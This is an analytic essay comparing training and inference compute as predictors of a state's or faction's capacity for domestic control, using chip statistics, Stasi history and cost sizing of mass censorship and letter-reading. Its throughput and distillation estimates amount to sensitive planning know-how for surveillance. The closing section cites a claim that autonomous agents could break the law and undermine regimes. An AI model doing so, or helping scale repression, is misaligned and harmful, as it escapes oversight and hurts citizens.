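# Training compute and inference compute as measures of a state's capacity for domestic control

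## What training and inference are, and what state control requires

AI uses computing power for training and inference. Training builds a model, the program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer, and inference runs the finished model on new inputs. A government that uses AI to read its citizens' messages, take down forbidden posts, write propaganda or decide benefit claims mostly uses computing power for inference, because each of those tasks requires running a model many times. Training the strongest models requires a large cluster of specialised chips working together. Anyone predicting where AI will help a government, or a faction inside one, control a population therefore has to decide which of the two capacities to count.

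The choice between training compute and inference compute can change how countries rank. Poleg charted the training compute of frontier models (the most capable models of their date) from a database of notable models, and in the August 2026 version the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. But the companies that build frontier models use only part of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*; smaller developers and people running downloadable models probably use a good share of the rest. A country with 100,000 chips in a single cluster would lead on training, while a country with 300,000 chips spread across thirty sites with no fast network between them would lead on inference. Renting also makes countries harder to rank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles in AI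 supercomputing, but it also cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners sell access over the internet.

### The two computations

A language model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. It reads and writes in tokens, which are units of text often a little shorter than a word, or pieces of an encoded image. During training, the computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Post-training continues the adjustment with smaller sets of worked examples, or with rewards for good answers, until the model follows instructions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that post-training typically takes much less compute than the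 main training run, though developers have since put far more compute into it. During inference, the parameters stay fixed while the model processes the input (prefill) and then writes its answer token by token (decode).

Engineers count the work in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and write FLOP/s for the rate. Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about 6. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on cheaper post-training, splits that figure into 2 for the same forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how far each parameter contributed to the error. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training data and T tokens of later use:

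- Training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP
- Inference ≈ 2 × N × T FLOP

These rules are approximations. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the training rule for all its experiments but notes that the actual compute varies with the implementation.

European Commission guidelines describe a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token gives the same number. To read a letter of 500 tokens, the finished model needs 2 × 3.8 billion × 500 FLOP, or 3.8 × 10¹². Training the model therefore took as much compute as reading about 20 billion such letters.

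A developer uses compute for training once per model and for inference every time the model runs. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) calculates the total by adding the compute for the training run to the inference compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model will ever process. Under the two rules, training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, regardless of the model's size. Inference therefore overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as its training data contained, which is about 10 trillion tokens in the Commission's example. A police force that fed the model 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would reach that total in about 100 days.

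Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, therefore replaces total parameters in the formula with active parameters, the ones each token passes through. A model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, takes about 40 billion FLOP per token to run, rather than 800 billion. Post-training includes inference. In the reinforcement-learning method that *sGPO* analyses, the model writes trial answers (2 FLOP per parameter per token), a frozen copy scores them for comparison (2 more), and then the model is updated (6). All of this counts as training because its purpose is to set parameters, but an observer watching the chips would see both training and inference.

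### Chips, tokens per day and finished training runs

People use the word "compute" for a stock, a flow and a past expenditure, and comparisons between countries go wrong when they mix them.

The stock of computing capacity consists of chips. To compare stocks made up of different chips, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all AI chips sold to date at more than 15 million H100e. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the combined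 capacity of five leading American developers at about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths of that total at most. National stocks can be much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025; the median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total stock.

Inference capacity, measured in tokens per day, is a flow produced by a stock of chips. The number of tokens depends on the model, the length of the input and how busy the chips are, so a figure for inference capacity is meaningful only if it specifies a model and an input length. The flow and the stock can also grow at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while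 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counting only H100e would have understated the growth in this kind of output by a factor of nearly 1.8.

A training run uses money and electricity to produce a file of parameters, which anyone who has it can copy and run. Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, a government that has never trained a model can run it on whatever chips it has. A country's record of training runs may therefore reveal little about what its police can do with AI.

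Operators can also switch the same chips between training and inference. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024, then divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Inference takes a larger share across the whole industry. Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

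### The labour that control took in East Germany

Long before machines could read, governments that wanted to control their populations had to collect information about people, make sense of it, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. They could enforce it through domestic coercion (the use of monitoring, threats and force against people in the country) or administrative control (the power to direct people through routine decisions on taxes, benefits, permits, courts and records). All four tasks required many staff, as the files of the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, show.

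East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in October 1989, up from 16,000 in 1956, according to the historian Jens Gieseke in *Staatssicherheit*, a collection of essays edited by Münkel (2015). That was one employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one for almost 600 at the Soviet KGB. The Stasi also had 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that this figure replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. Together, staff and informants made up roughly one person in 57 in a country of 16 million. Only a fairly small part of the staff pursued dissidents, critical writers and churches. Far more worked on mass surveillance and the bureaucracy it needed.

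Mail control is an example of how Stasi officers spent their time. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files, full-time officers in postal uniforms worked in closed rooms inside East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices. They checked envelopes against boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took suspicious letters to Stasi buildings, where other officers steamed them open, copied them and resealed them. They normally had twelve hours for this. The officers also kept a card index of who wrote to whom. In October 1989, 2,192 officers worked in mail control.

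Even so, the Stasi collected more than it could read or analyse. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one sorter got through 4,000 to 6,000 items a shift and one reader about 800 letters a day, but Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on interception in Münkel's volume, doubts that anyone could keep up the reader's pace. Machines in the Leipzig district could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift, but the Stasi did not have the people to run such machines everywhere and evaluate the letters. By the late 1980s it also had the equipment to listen to as many as 4,000 domestic calls at once, but nowhere near enough staff to analyse them. Schneier (2023) argues in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* that phones and payment cards long ago made it cheap to record where people go and whom they talk to, but that understanding what they say took a human listener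 until language models could summarise and sort conversations by the million.

Party leaders often disliked or ignored the secret reports that the Stasi sent them from 1953 to 1989, a further limit that more reading capacity would not have removed. Walter Ulbricht, the party chief, complained in 1957 that reports on the public mood damaged the party, and the regular bulletin stopped that year. In November 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, told parliament that much of what his ministry had reported had gone unheeded.

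The Stasi's enforcement methods varied with the target. In 1988 courts tried 2,572 people on the basis of Stasi investigations and convicted nearly half of them of trying to cross the border illegally. By then the Stasi preferred quieter methods against organised opponents, because arrests hurt East Germany's reputation abroad. It spread damaging stories about them and arranged for them to fail at work. Such methods require detailed knowledge of a person's life and state control of jobs, and they do not work against a crowd. In June 1953 a workers' uprising took the Stasi by surprise, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising. In autumn 1989 the Stasi's heavily armed officers did not resist the opening of the Wall or the occupation of their own offices.

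### Regimes and factions

Those two dates bear on who is exercising control. An established regime already has police, courts, registers and access to the telephone network. Like the Stasi, it takes in more material each day than its staff can read, and this problem lasts as long as the regime does.

A faction seizing power has few people and perhaps only days to act. It needs to know who will resist, keep its own plans secret and make enough soldiers and officials obey. A steady capacity to read everyone's mail helps little with this. One very capable model, or brief control of someone else's data centre, might help more.

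A faction that has seized power has to carry on the regime's work, but it cannot be sure that the regime's staff will obey. East Germany's ruling party had a milder version of this worry about the Stasi. From the mid-1950s it barred the Stasi from spying on the party apparatus without approval from the top, and almost every Stasi employee was a party member, answerable to the party as well as to the ministry. Software that did officials' work would ease this problem, because it would not leak or refuse illegal orders, as Barak (2026) argues in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*.

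### Three candidate answers

Training compute may be the better predictor of a state's capacity for control. It would be if control tasks need abilities that only frontier models have, and if the countries that build those models can keep them from everyone else. Governments with the largest training clusters would then probably gain this capacity first, and others would probably have to ask them for access.

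Inference capacity may predict a state's capacity for domestic control better than training compute does. Whether it does depends on the minimum adequate model, the least capable model that does a given control task well enough for the authority using it. If an open-weight model can judge a letter about as well as a Stasi evaluator could, a better model adds little, and the government that can process more letters a day has the advantage. The small-model example supports this view on cost, because the total cost of mass reading exceeds the cost of training within months, but it doesn't show whether a model of that size reads well enough.

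Data, staff and institutions may limit state control more than either kind of compute does. A government without access to private messages has none to run its models on, and one whose leaders ignore reports or whose police will not act gains little from reading faster. If so, chip counts should add almost nothing to a forecast of repression once researchers allow for how rich and how authoritarian a country is. East Germany supports this explanation for deciding and enforcing, but it supports the case for inference compute when it comes to reading, because the Stasi had access to letters and telephone lines but too few people to go through them all.

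## The hardware that training and inference need, and how far one can replace the other

The same chip can train a model or run one, but the two jobs use different parts of the chip and very different networks. A country can therefore be well equipped for inference but badly equipped for training.

### One cluster or many sites

A training run on thousands of chips repeats one step many thousands of times. Each group of chips runs the model on its own slice of the training text and works out how every parameter should change. The groups then average their corrections over the network and apply the average, so they all start the next step with the same model. Because the groups have to wait for each other, one slow chip delays all the others. Yicai's *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (2026), an article on China's prospects in inference, describes the network that turns tens of thousands of chips into one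 machine as the hardest barrier to frontier training.

A rough calculation shows why. Training a model with 70 billion parameters produces 70 billion corrections at every step, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each group has to send at least that much. If a step covers four million tokens of text, 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit peak finish the arithmetic in about four seconds. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) describes servers that can send about 100 gigabytes per second, which would add a second or two to each step. Over a 10-gigabit internet line, the exchange would take nearly two minutes, and the chips would sit idle for most of that time.

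For inference, an operator can copy the trained model's parameters to any number of sites. Each copy serves its own users without exchanging data with the rest, so ordinary networks between copies are good enough.

A single copy of a large model needs fast links because it has to run on several chips. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its V3 and R1 models on groups of 32 Nvidia H800 chips to process input and groups of 144 to generate output. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model from DeepSeek's rival StepFun that has about half as many parameters in total, but a similar number active per token, and is designed to generate output on 32 chips. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fit on one small card. A country with 10,000 chips at each of thirty sites could therefore run the largest models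 at every site, but if the same chips were spread across office computers, one in each, it could run only small models.

### Reading is cheap and writing is slow

A chip runs a model by fetching the model's parameters from memory and doing arithmetic with them. During prefill, when the model reads its input, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it on every token. During decode, when the model writes its output one token at a time, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token. Yicai gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100. For each token the model writes, the chip needs about 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Both figures follow from the chip's specifications, because it has to move 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second and perform 140 billion operations at nearly 2,000 trillion per second.

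With those numbers, reading a 500-token letter takes 35 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only one 21-millisecond fetch, so arithmetic limits the speed. Writing a 500-token reply takes 500 fetches, or about 10.5 seconds. Real chips are slower in both stages, but tests show the same limiting resource. In *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), four models run on Nvidia's older A100 left about 97% of its memory bandwidth unused while reading 4,000-token texts. In simulations reported in *SPAD* (2025), cutting an H100's memory bandwidth by a quarter slowed reading by only 8%.

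Operators reduce the chip time per reply by batching, which means writing the next token for many users after each fetch. If 50 users share the fetches, the 10.5-second reply takes about 0.2 seconds of chip time. Batching is limited because the chip has to store in memory and fetch notes on each user's text so far (the KV cache), and because the earliest users have to wait while a batch fills. A censor who has to block a post before anyone sees it can therefore batch less than a police force that goes through yesterday's messages overnight.

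Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) turns this into a model of how much text a given set of chips can produce. It assumes that arithmetic and memory traffic can overlap, so that the slower one determines the total:

time = max(compute time, bandwidth time)

The worked case is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. It runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For B users at once, the rack needs roughly:

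| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Memory traffic (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens per user | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing 1,000 tokens per user | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 comes from the parameters. They fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack can fetch in 0.87 milliseconds, and it has to do so 1,000 times. The terms in B under memory traffic are the users' KV caches. Operators can also have the chips read the next batch of inputs while the current batch waits on memory, so Epoch AI adds up each column and takes the larger sum:

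time ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With 100 users, the rack would generate about 109,000 tokens per second. With about 870, it would generate about 667,000, and beyond that more users would not raise the total because arithmetic is the bottleneck. Longer inputs lower this threshold considerably, to about 130 users at 25,000 tokens.

These are ideal figures. Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and found that the predictions overestimated real speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. The predictions fit best when they assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These assumptions lowered the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Both numbers include speculative decoding,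 in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. The fastest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so even the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

### Which control tasks read and which write

In classification, most of the computation goes to processing input. A model that sorts messages into harmless and suspicious processes hundreds of input tokens and generates only one or two. Video is similar, since an encoder turns each frame into input tokens and the model returns a label or a short description. A country's capacity for such work is best judged by how fast its chips can do arithmetic, which H100-equivalents measure fairly well.

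Propaganda is the opposite case, because nearly all the time goes into writing. A 100-token instruction can produce a 500-token post. The posts can at least be generated in large batches, because nobody is waiting for any particular one. AI agents are in between. They read far more than they write (Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens in and 1,000 out as typical of a coding agent's request), but for each token they write, the chips must fetch a long KV cache as well as the parameters. Agents also spend much of their time running code and searching databases, which ordinary processors do. Yicai cites Intel's estimate that data centres are moving from one ordinary processor per eight AI chips, the ratio for training, to one per four for inference, and might approach one to one as agents spread.

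Reasoning can turn a task that mostly involves reading text into one that mostly involves generating it. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and on average they produce about eight times as many tokens as other models, according to an Epoch AI figure quoted by Yicai. Suppose a censor's model has to generate 1,000 tokens of reasoning to decide whether a joke about a leader is seditious. On the H100 above, with no batching, each verdict would take 21 seconds instead of a few hundredths of a second. The hardware a censor needs depends heavily on the minimum adequate model. Inexpensive arithmetic capacity is enough if a small model can give the right label straight away, but the censor also needs a lot of fast memory if the task takes long reasoning.

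### Old, weak and restricted chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits on arithmetic. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* compares it with three other chips in use in China, and estimates what each costs to rent:

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte fetched | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1,980 (8-bit) | 3.35 | 591 | 2.00 |
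| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 4.00 | 74 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 (16-bit) | 2.00 | 156 | 0.75 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280 (16-bit) | 1.60 | 175 | about 0.67 |

The H800, an earlier export version of the H100, matches it on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth, so it should process input slowly and generate output fast. Liu calculates that 16 H20s would take at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,000-token input with a DeepSeek model, while 16 H100s would take 38. Nvidia's customers knew early that the restrictions had not limited output generation. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported, before mass production began, that one of three new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

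Measurements support this for a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second from a server of H20s with enlarged memory, against 384 reported for Nvidia's much newer B300. The H20 does worse than its bandwidth suggests when it serves many users at once. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that the payments company Ant Group, which runs H20s on a very large scale, read 16,500 tokens and wrote 5,700 per second per server with a DeepSeek model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 read and 22,300 written for H100 servers. The H100 test used inputs half as long, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but input length alone is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference in writing speed.

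The design of the model probably explains a good part of it. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its KV cache, which requires extra arithmetic, about 512 operations for each byte of cache. An H20 can do only 74 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. By StepFun's estimates, a million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 cost about 7 cents on the H800 and 16 on the H20. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has a larger cache and needs less arithmetic, is cheaper on the H20, at under 8 cents compared with 14 on the H800. StepFun built its own model to suit weak chips, and its estimated cost is 6 to 8 cents on all four chips. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of chip. *RoofLang* (2026) calculates that on the same 64 GB300 chips, DeepSeek V4 Flash can generate text 9.6 times as fast as GLM-5.3 with 64,000 tokens of context, and 16.7 times as fast with a million.

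In an H100-equivalent count, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, which is about right for reading text but too low for most writing. A weak chip can still read a lot of text if the model is small. At half its peak rate, one H20 running an 8-billion-parameter model would read about 18 letters of 500 tokens each every second, or 1.6 million letters a day. The Stasi claimed that one reader could get through 800 letters a day, so the chip would match about 2,000 readers.

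Chips with cheaper memory also suit reading the prompt, the stage called prefill. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is expensive and subject to export controls, and most of its speed goes unused during prefill. *HBM Is Not All You Need* therefore proposes reading on chips with GDDR, the memory in gaming cards, and writing the output on chips with HBM. Operators of large services already separate the two stages because they interfere with each other on a shared chip, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Huawei has planned two versions of its next Ascend chip, one for each stage. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND judged that a ban on HBM probably hurts inference more than training. Such a ban should hurt a propaganda office, which has to generate long texts, more than a censor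 who needs only one-word verdicts.

American policy on complete chips has changed several times. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for the H200, which has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The chips already delivered can keep running models for years.

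China can also link many weak chips into one unit, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does with 384 Ascend chips. Huawei reports that each chip generated over 1,920 tokens per second running DeepSeek-R1, while each user received 20 per second. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 per chip. Management can matter about as much as hardware. China Mobile told Yicai that a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips in Gansu province began at 67% utilisation and rose above 90% after engineers reworked the software.

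Some inference needs no data centre. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, does roughly 8 billion operations per picture, so a camera chip capable of a trillion operations per second could easily run it on ten frames a second. Networks of that size can detect a face or a number plate. A language model that can describe a scene is much harder to fit into a camera, mainly because of memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one user or camera feed at a time. Nvidia's small L4 card reached 81% of its memory bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, which works out at about 15 tokens per second. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but reached only 27% of it, so it was less than four times as fast. A chip with a sixth of the L4's bandwidth would produce two or three tokens per second. Cameras will therefore probably pick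 out faces, plates and unusual movement, and send only those frames to a larger model elsewhere. Counts of data-centre chips leave out the inference done in the cameras.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers can often get the same performance from different mixes of training and inference. Four methods matter most:

- **Training a small model for longer.** The usual recipe for the best model per unit of training compute is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers who expect heavy use train a smaller model on far more text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite gains even beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.
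- **Distillation.** A large model writes answers and a small model learns to imitate them.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question many times, and a checker or a vote picks one answer.
- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes more intermediate steps before it answers.

The first two use training compute to reduce the compute needed for each later use. A government with a lot to read would quickly recover the compute it used for distillation. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model labels a billion tokens of intercepted mail, and an 8-billion-parameter model then trains on them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the labelling takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training takes 0.5 × 10²⁰. Using the small model instead of the large one then saves 6.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per 500-token letter, so the savings exceed the compute used for distillation after about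 three million letters. None of this work requires a frontier-sized cluster.

Repeated sampling and longer reasoning use more inference to make up for weaker training. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, at least one of 20 attempts will be right 88% of the time, but that helps only if someone can tell which one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate how much training inference can replace. When answers are easy to check, up to a million times more inference can make up for up to a thousand times less training. When checking is hard, the limit is about 28 times more inference for 10 times less training.

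A program can be tested by running it, but most judgments about people have no such test. A censor could instead run the model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that, when there are two possible answers, adding votes moves accuracy towards 100% on questions that the model gets right more than half the time, and towards zero on those that it gets right less than half the time. A model that recognises one kind of coded criticism 40% of the time would, with 101 votes, recognise it about 2% of the time. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model, where extra inference beats extra training if the judge of the answers is good and the task is easy enough. More attempts also cannot supply a skill that the model lacks. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' account, the success rate on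 some share of tasks is zero.

### The argument for roughly equal budgets

If increasing training compute by some factor lets a developer cut inference compute by about the same factor, it should use about the same amount of compute for training and inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Ten times more training compute would let it cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of quality, for a total of 20 units instead of 101.

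The general rule allows for unequal rates. Suppose a cut of β factors of ten in training compute can be offset by an increase of α factors of ten in inference compute. If a system uses training compute T and inference compute I, then every pair (10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I) performs equally well. If T and I already give the smallest total, a small change in t barely changes that total, which requires αI = βT. Training's share of the total is therefore α/(α + β). If replacing a tenfold cut in training takes a hundredfold increase in inference, α is 2, β is 1, and training should get two thirds. For one budget to be ten times the other, α and β would have to differ by a factor of about ten, and the survey's figures are far from that.

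Early usage figures are consistent with Epoch AI's argument. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day at the time, or 36 trillion a year, while models were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which took three times as much compute as a generated token. Google reported that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Epoch AI says the argument could fail because developers could exhaust the known methods of saving inference compute, because they cannot foresee demand, or because memory bandwidth might constrain inference more than training.

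The argument has a more basic limit for governments, because it applies only to organisations that pay for both training and inference. A security service that downloads an open-weight model gets the training free, so it can spend nearly all of its budget on inference. Training and inference compute can therefore be roughly equal across the world's developers even if the balance differs greatly between countries.

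Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the trade-off into a single score for regulators, whose rules mostly look at training compute alone:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With equal weights, a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹² on a task gets the same score as one that used 10²⁴ and 10¹⁴. The formula agrees with Epoch AI's rule. If total inference compute rises in proportion to compute per task, reaching a given score takes the least total compute when training's share is a/(a + b), where a and b are the weights on training and inference.

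The paper calls the formula imperfect and gives no values for a and b, which would have to come from data on each kind of task. They also may not be constant. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical study of a simple linear model, finds that the benefit of repeated sampling depends on how well trained the model already is. Training helps more than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference would imply, as long as it keeps reducing the share of hard cases. The formula also puts no limit on the gains from inference, so it implies that enough inference could in principle make up for almost no training.

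Another problem with using the score to measure state control is that it doesn't separate a model's ability from the number of times a government can run it. If the inference term means compute per task, the score leaves out how many people a government can watch. If it means total compute, a police force that runs the same poor model on ten times as many letters gets a higher score, as though it had a better model. To forecast control, we need to know separately whether the available models are good enough for the task and how many times the government can run them.

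### Moving chips from one job to the other

A training cluster can easily switch to inference. It has fast chips and ample memory, and its network is better than inference needs. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s could run nearly 1,400 copies of Kimi K2.6 at one rack each. Software is no obstacle, because LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes open-source programs that could both serve DeepSeek-V4 and train it further on the day it was released. A government with a large training cluster therefore also has large inference capacity, provided it has a model to run and is willing to interrupt training.

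Training on inference hardware is much harder than running inference on training hardware. Chips scattered over many sites lack the network needed to exchange data at each training step. Chips such as the H20 are also slow at arithmetic, and it takes nearly seven of them to match one H100. Operators can run models with free software on many brands of chip, but Yicai describes training as highly dependent on the software that Nvidia has built up over almost twenty years. Buyers are also reluctant to risk a months-long training run on an untested platform, whereas they can try new inference chips on a small part of their traffic.

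Post-training by reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because generating the trial answers is ordinary inference. Machines at distant sites can do it, sending back text and occasionally receiving new parameters. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on volunteers' computers around the world, with about four times as much compute used for inference as for training. That is one project with a small model by frontier standards, and inference's share of the compute varies with the method. By the count in *sGPO*, running the model takes 4 of every 10 FLOP per token. The share is higher if the trainer discards many of the trial answers, and higher still when measured in chip time, because generating text leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

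Heim expected the line between training and running a model to become increasingly blurred, both for this reason and because developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Generating text faster therefore also speeds up training, which StepFun gives as one of its reasons for making generation cheaper. A country with many H20s and only a modest cluster of stronger chips could use the H20s to generate trial answers and the cluster to update the parameters. It could in this way adapt an open-weight model to censorship or police work, but it would still depend on someone else having trained that model from scratch.

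## Arguments about which quantity gives a government or faction power at home

A government with a downloaded model and its own chips may not need a training cluster, depending on what it wants AI to do. Writers who see AI as a replacement for clerks and censors mostly care how many copies of a model a ruler can run. Those who worry about coups care more about who has the best model or who trained it.

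### Replacing the obedient bureaucracy

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, does not compare training with inference in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, but his argument mostly supports inference. It goes roughly like this:

1. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large bureaucracy that would obey orders to spy on citizens and control them.
2. AI could do much of this work, and it would obey whoever controls its training or the instructions it receives.
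3. The state already has a monopoly on violence, so it needs no new robots or weapons.
4. The work does not take the intelligence of a Nobel laureate.
5. A leader could therefore gain a fully obedient bureaucracy from AI at or near its present level.

If step 4 is right, a better model adds little once an adequate one exists. The government's capacity for domestic control is then limited by how many cases its chips can process in a day.

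Barak's example is an American tax agency staffed by AI, which he thinks is nearly possible with current models. Its leaders could open tax investigations against many of their political enemies. Each AI agent might follow the law in its own case but have no way of knowing why it got that case, because it starts each task without knowledge of the news or the other cases. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that this month's files all belong to critics of the president.

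The example combines two advantages, volume and obedience. Volume matters when the targets number in the millions. A large tax agency already has enough staff to audit 5,000 of a leader's opponents, but the leader needs staff who will not refuse or talk to journalists. Obedience depends on the model's training and instructions, so chip counts do not measure it.

Human officials slow leaders down. Schneier (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, notes that a new president's sweeping orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do. When he wrote, American agencies had already disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications, but he considered replacing civil servants with AI a new idea.

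Barak counts East Germany's informants, about one percent of the population, as part of the bureaucracy that AI could replace. Bakalar, replying to him on the forum LessWrong, doubts that informants were bureaucrats. The distinction matters because a language model can do the work of a Stasi officer who read letters, but informants reported what friends said in person. AI can replace them only if those conversations leave a record. Bakalar also thinks that AI, like bureaucracy, obscures who is morally responsible. If so, some officials might approve a model's list of names when they would have refused to draw up the list themselves.

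Screening a whole population is harder than auditing known opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that active dissidents are rare, so even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system judges 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it would find 99 of the 100 threats and flag about 10,000 other people. If police check every alert by hand, they lose the speed that made AI attractive. If they act without checking, they punish thousands of people who pose no threat and cause a backlash.

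Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but their example doesn't show that. At 99.99% accuracy the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, one for each real threat, and a government might get closer to that accuracy with a better model or a slower second check of the flagged cases. Their other reasons are harder to answer. People change their slang and habits once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. The minimum adequate model for mass screening may therefore have to be quite capable, and that minimum may keep rising, which would make training more important than Barak's argument suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, as Barak's tax agency would.

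*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions whether AI would stay obedient, arguing that authoritarian states depend on loyalty to the party or the nation, which a machine can only simulate. Autonomous AI agents could behave unpredictably, break the law and undermine the regime, while the workers they displace could become disaffected. Disobedience could be a serious problem with agents that have wide powers and long tasks, but it is a much smaller one with a model that sorts letters into two piles, because the model can do little else and officials can check a sample of its work.

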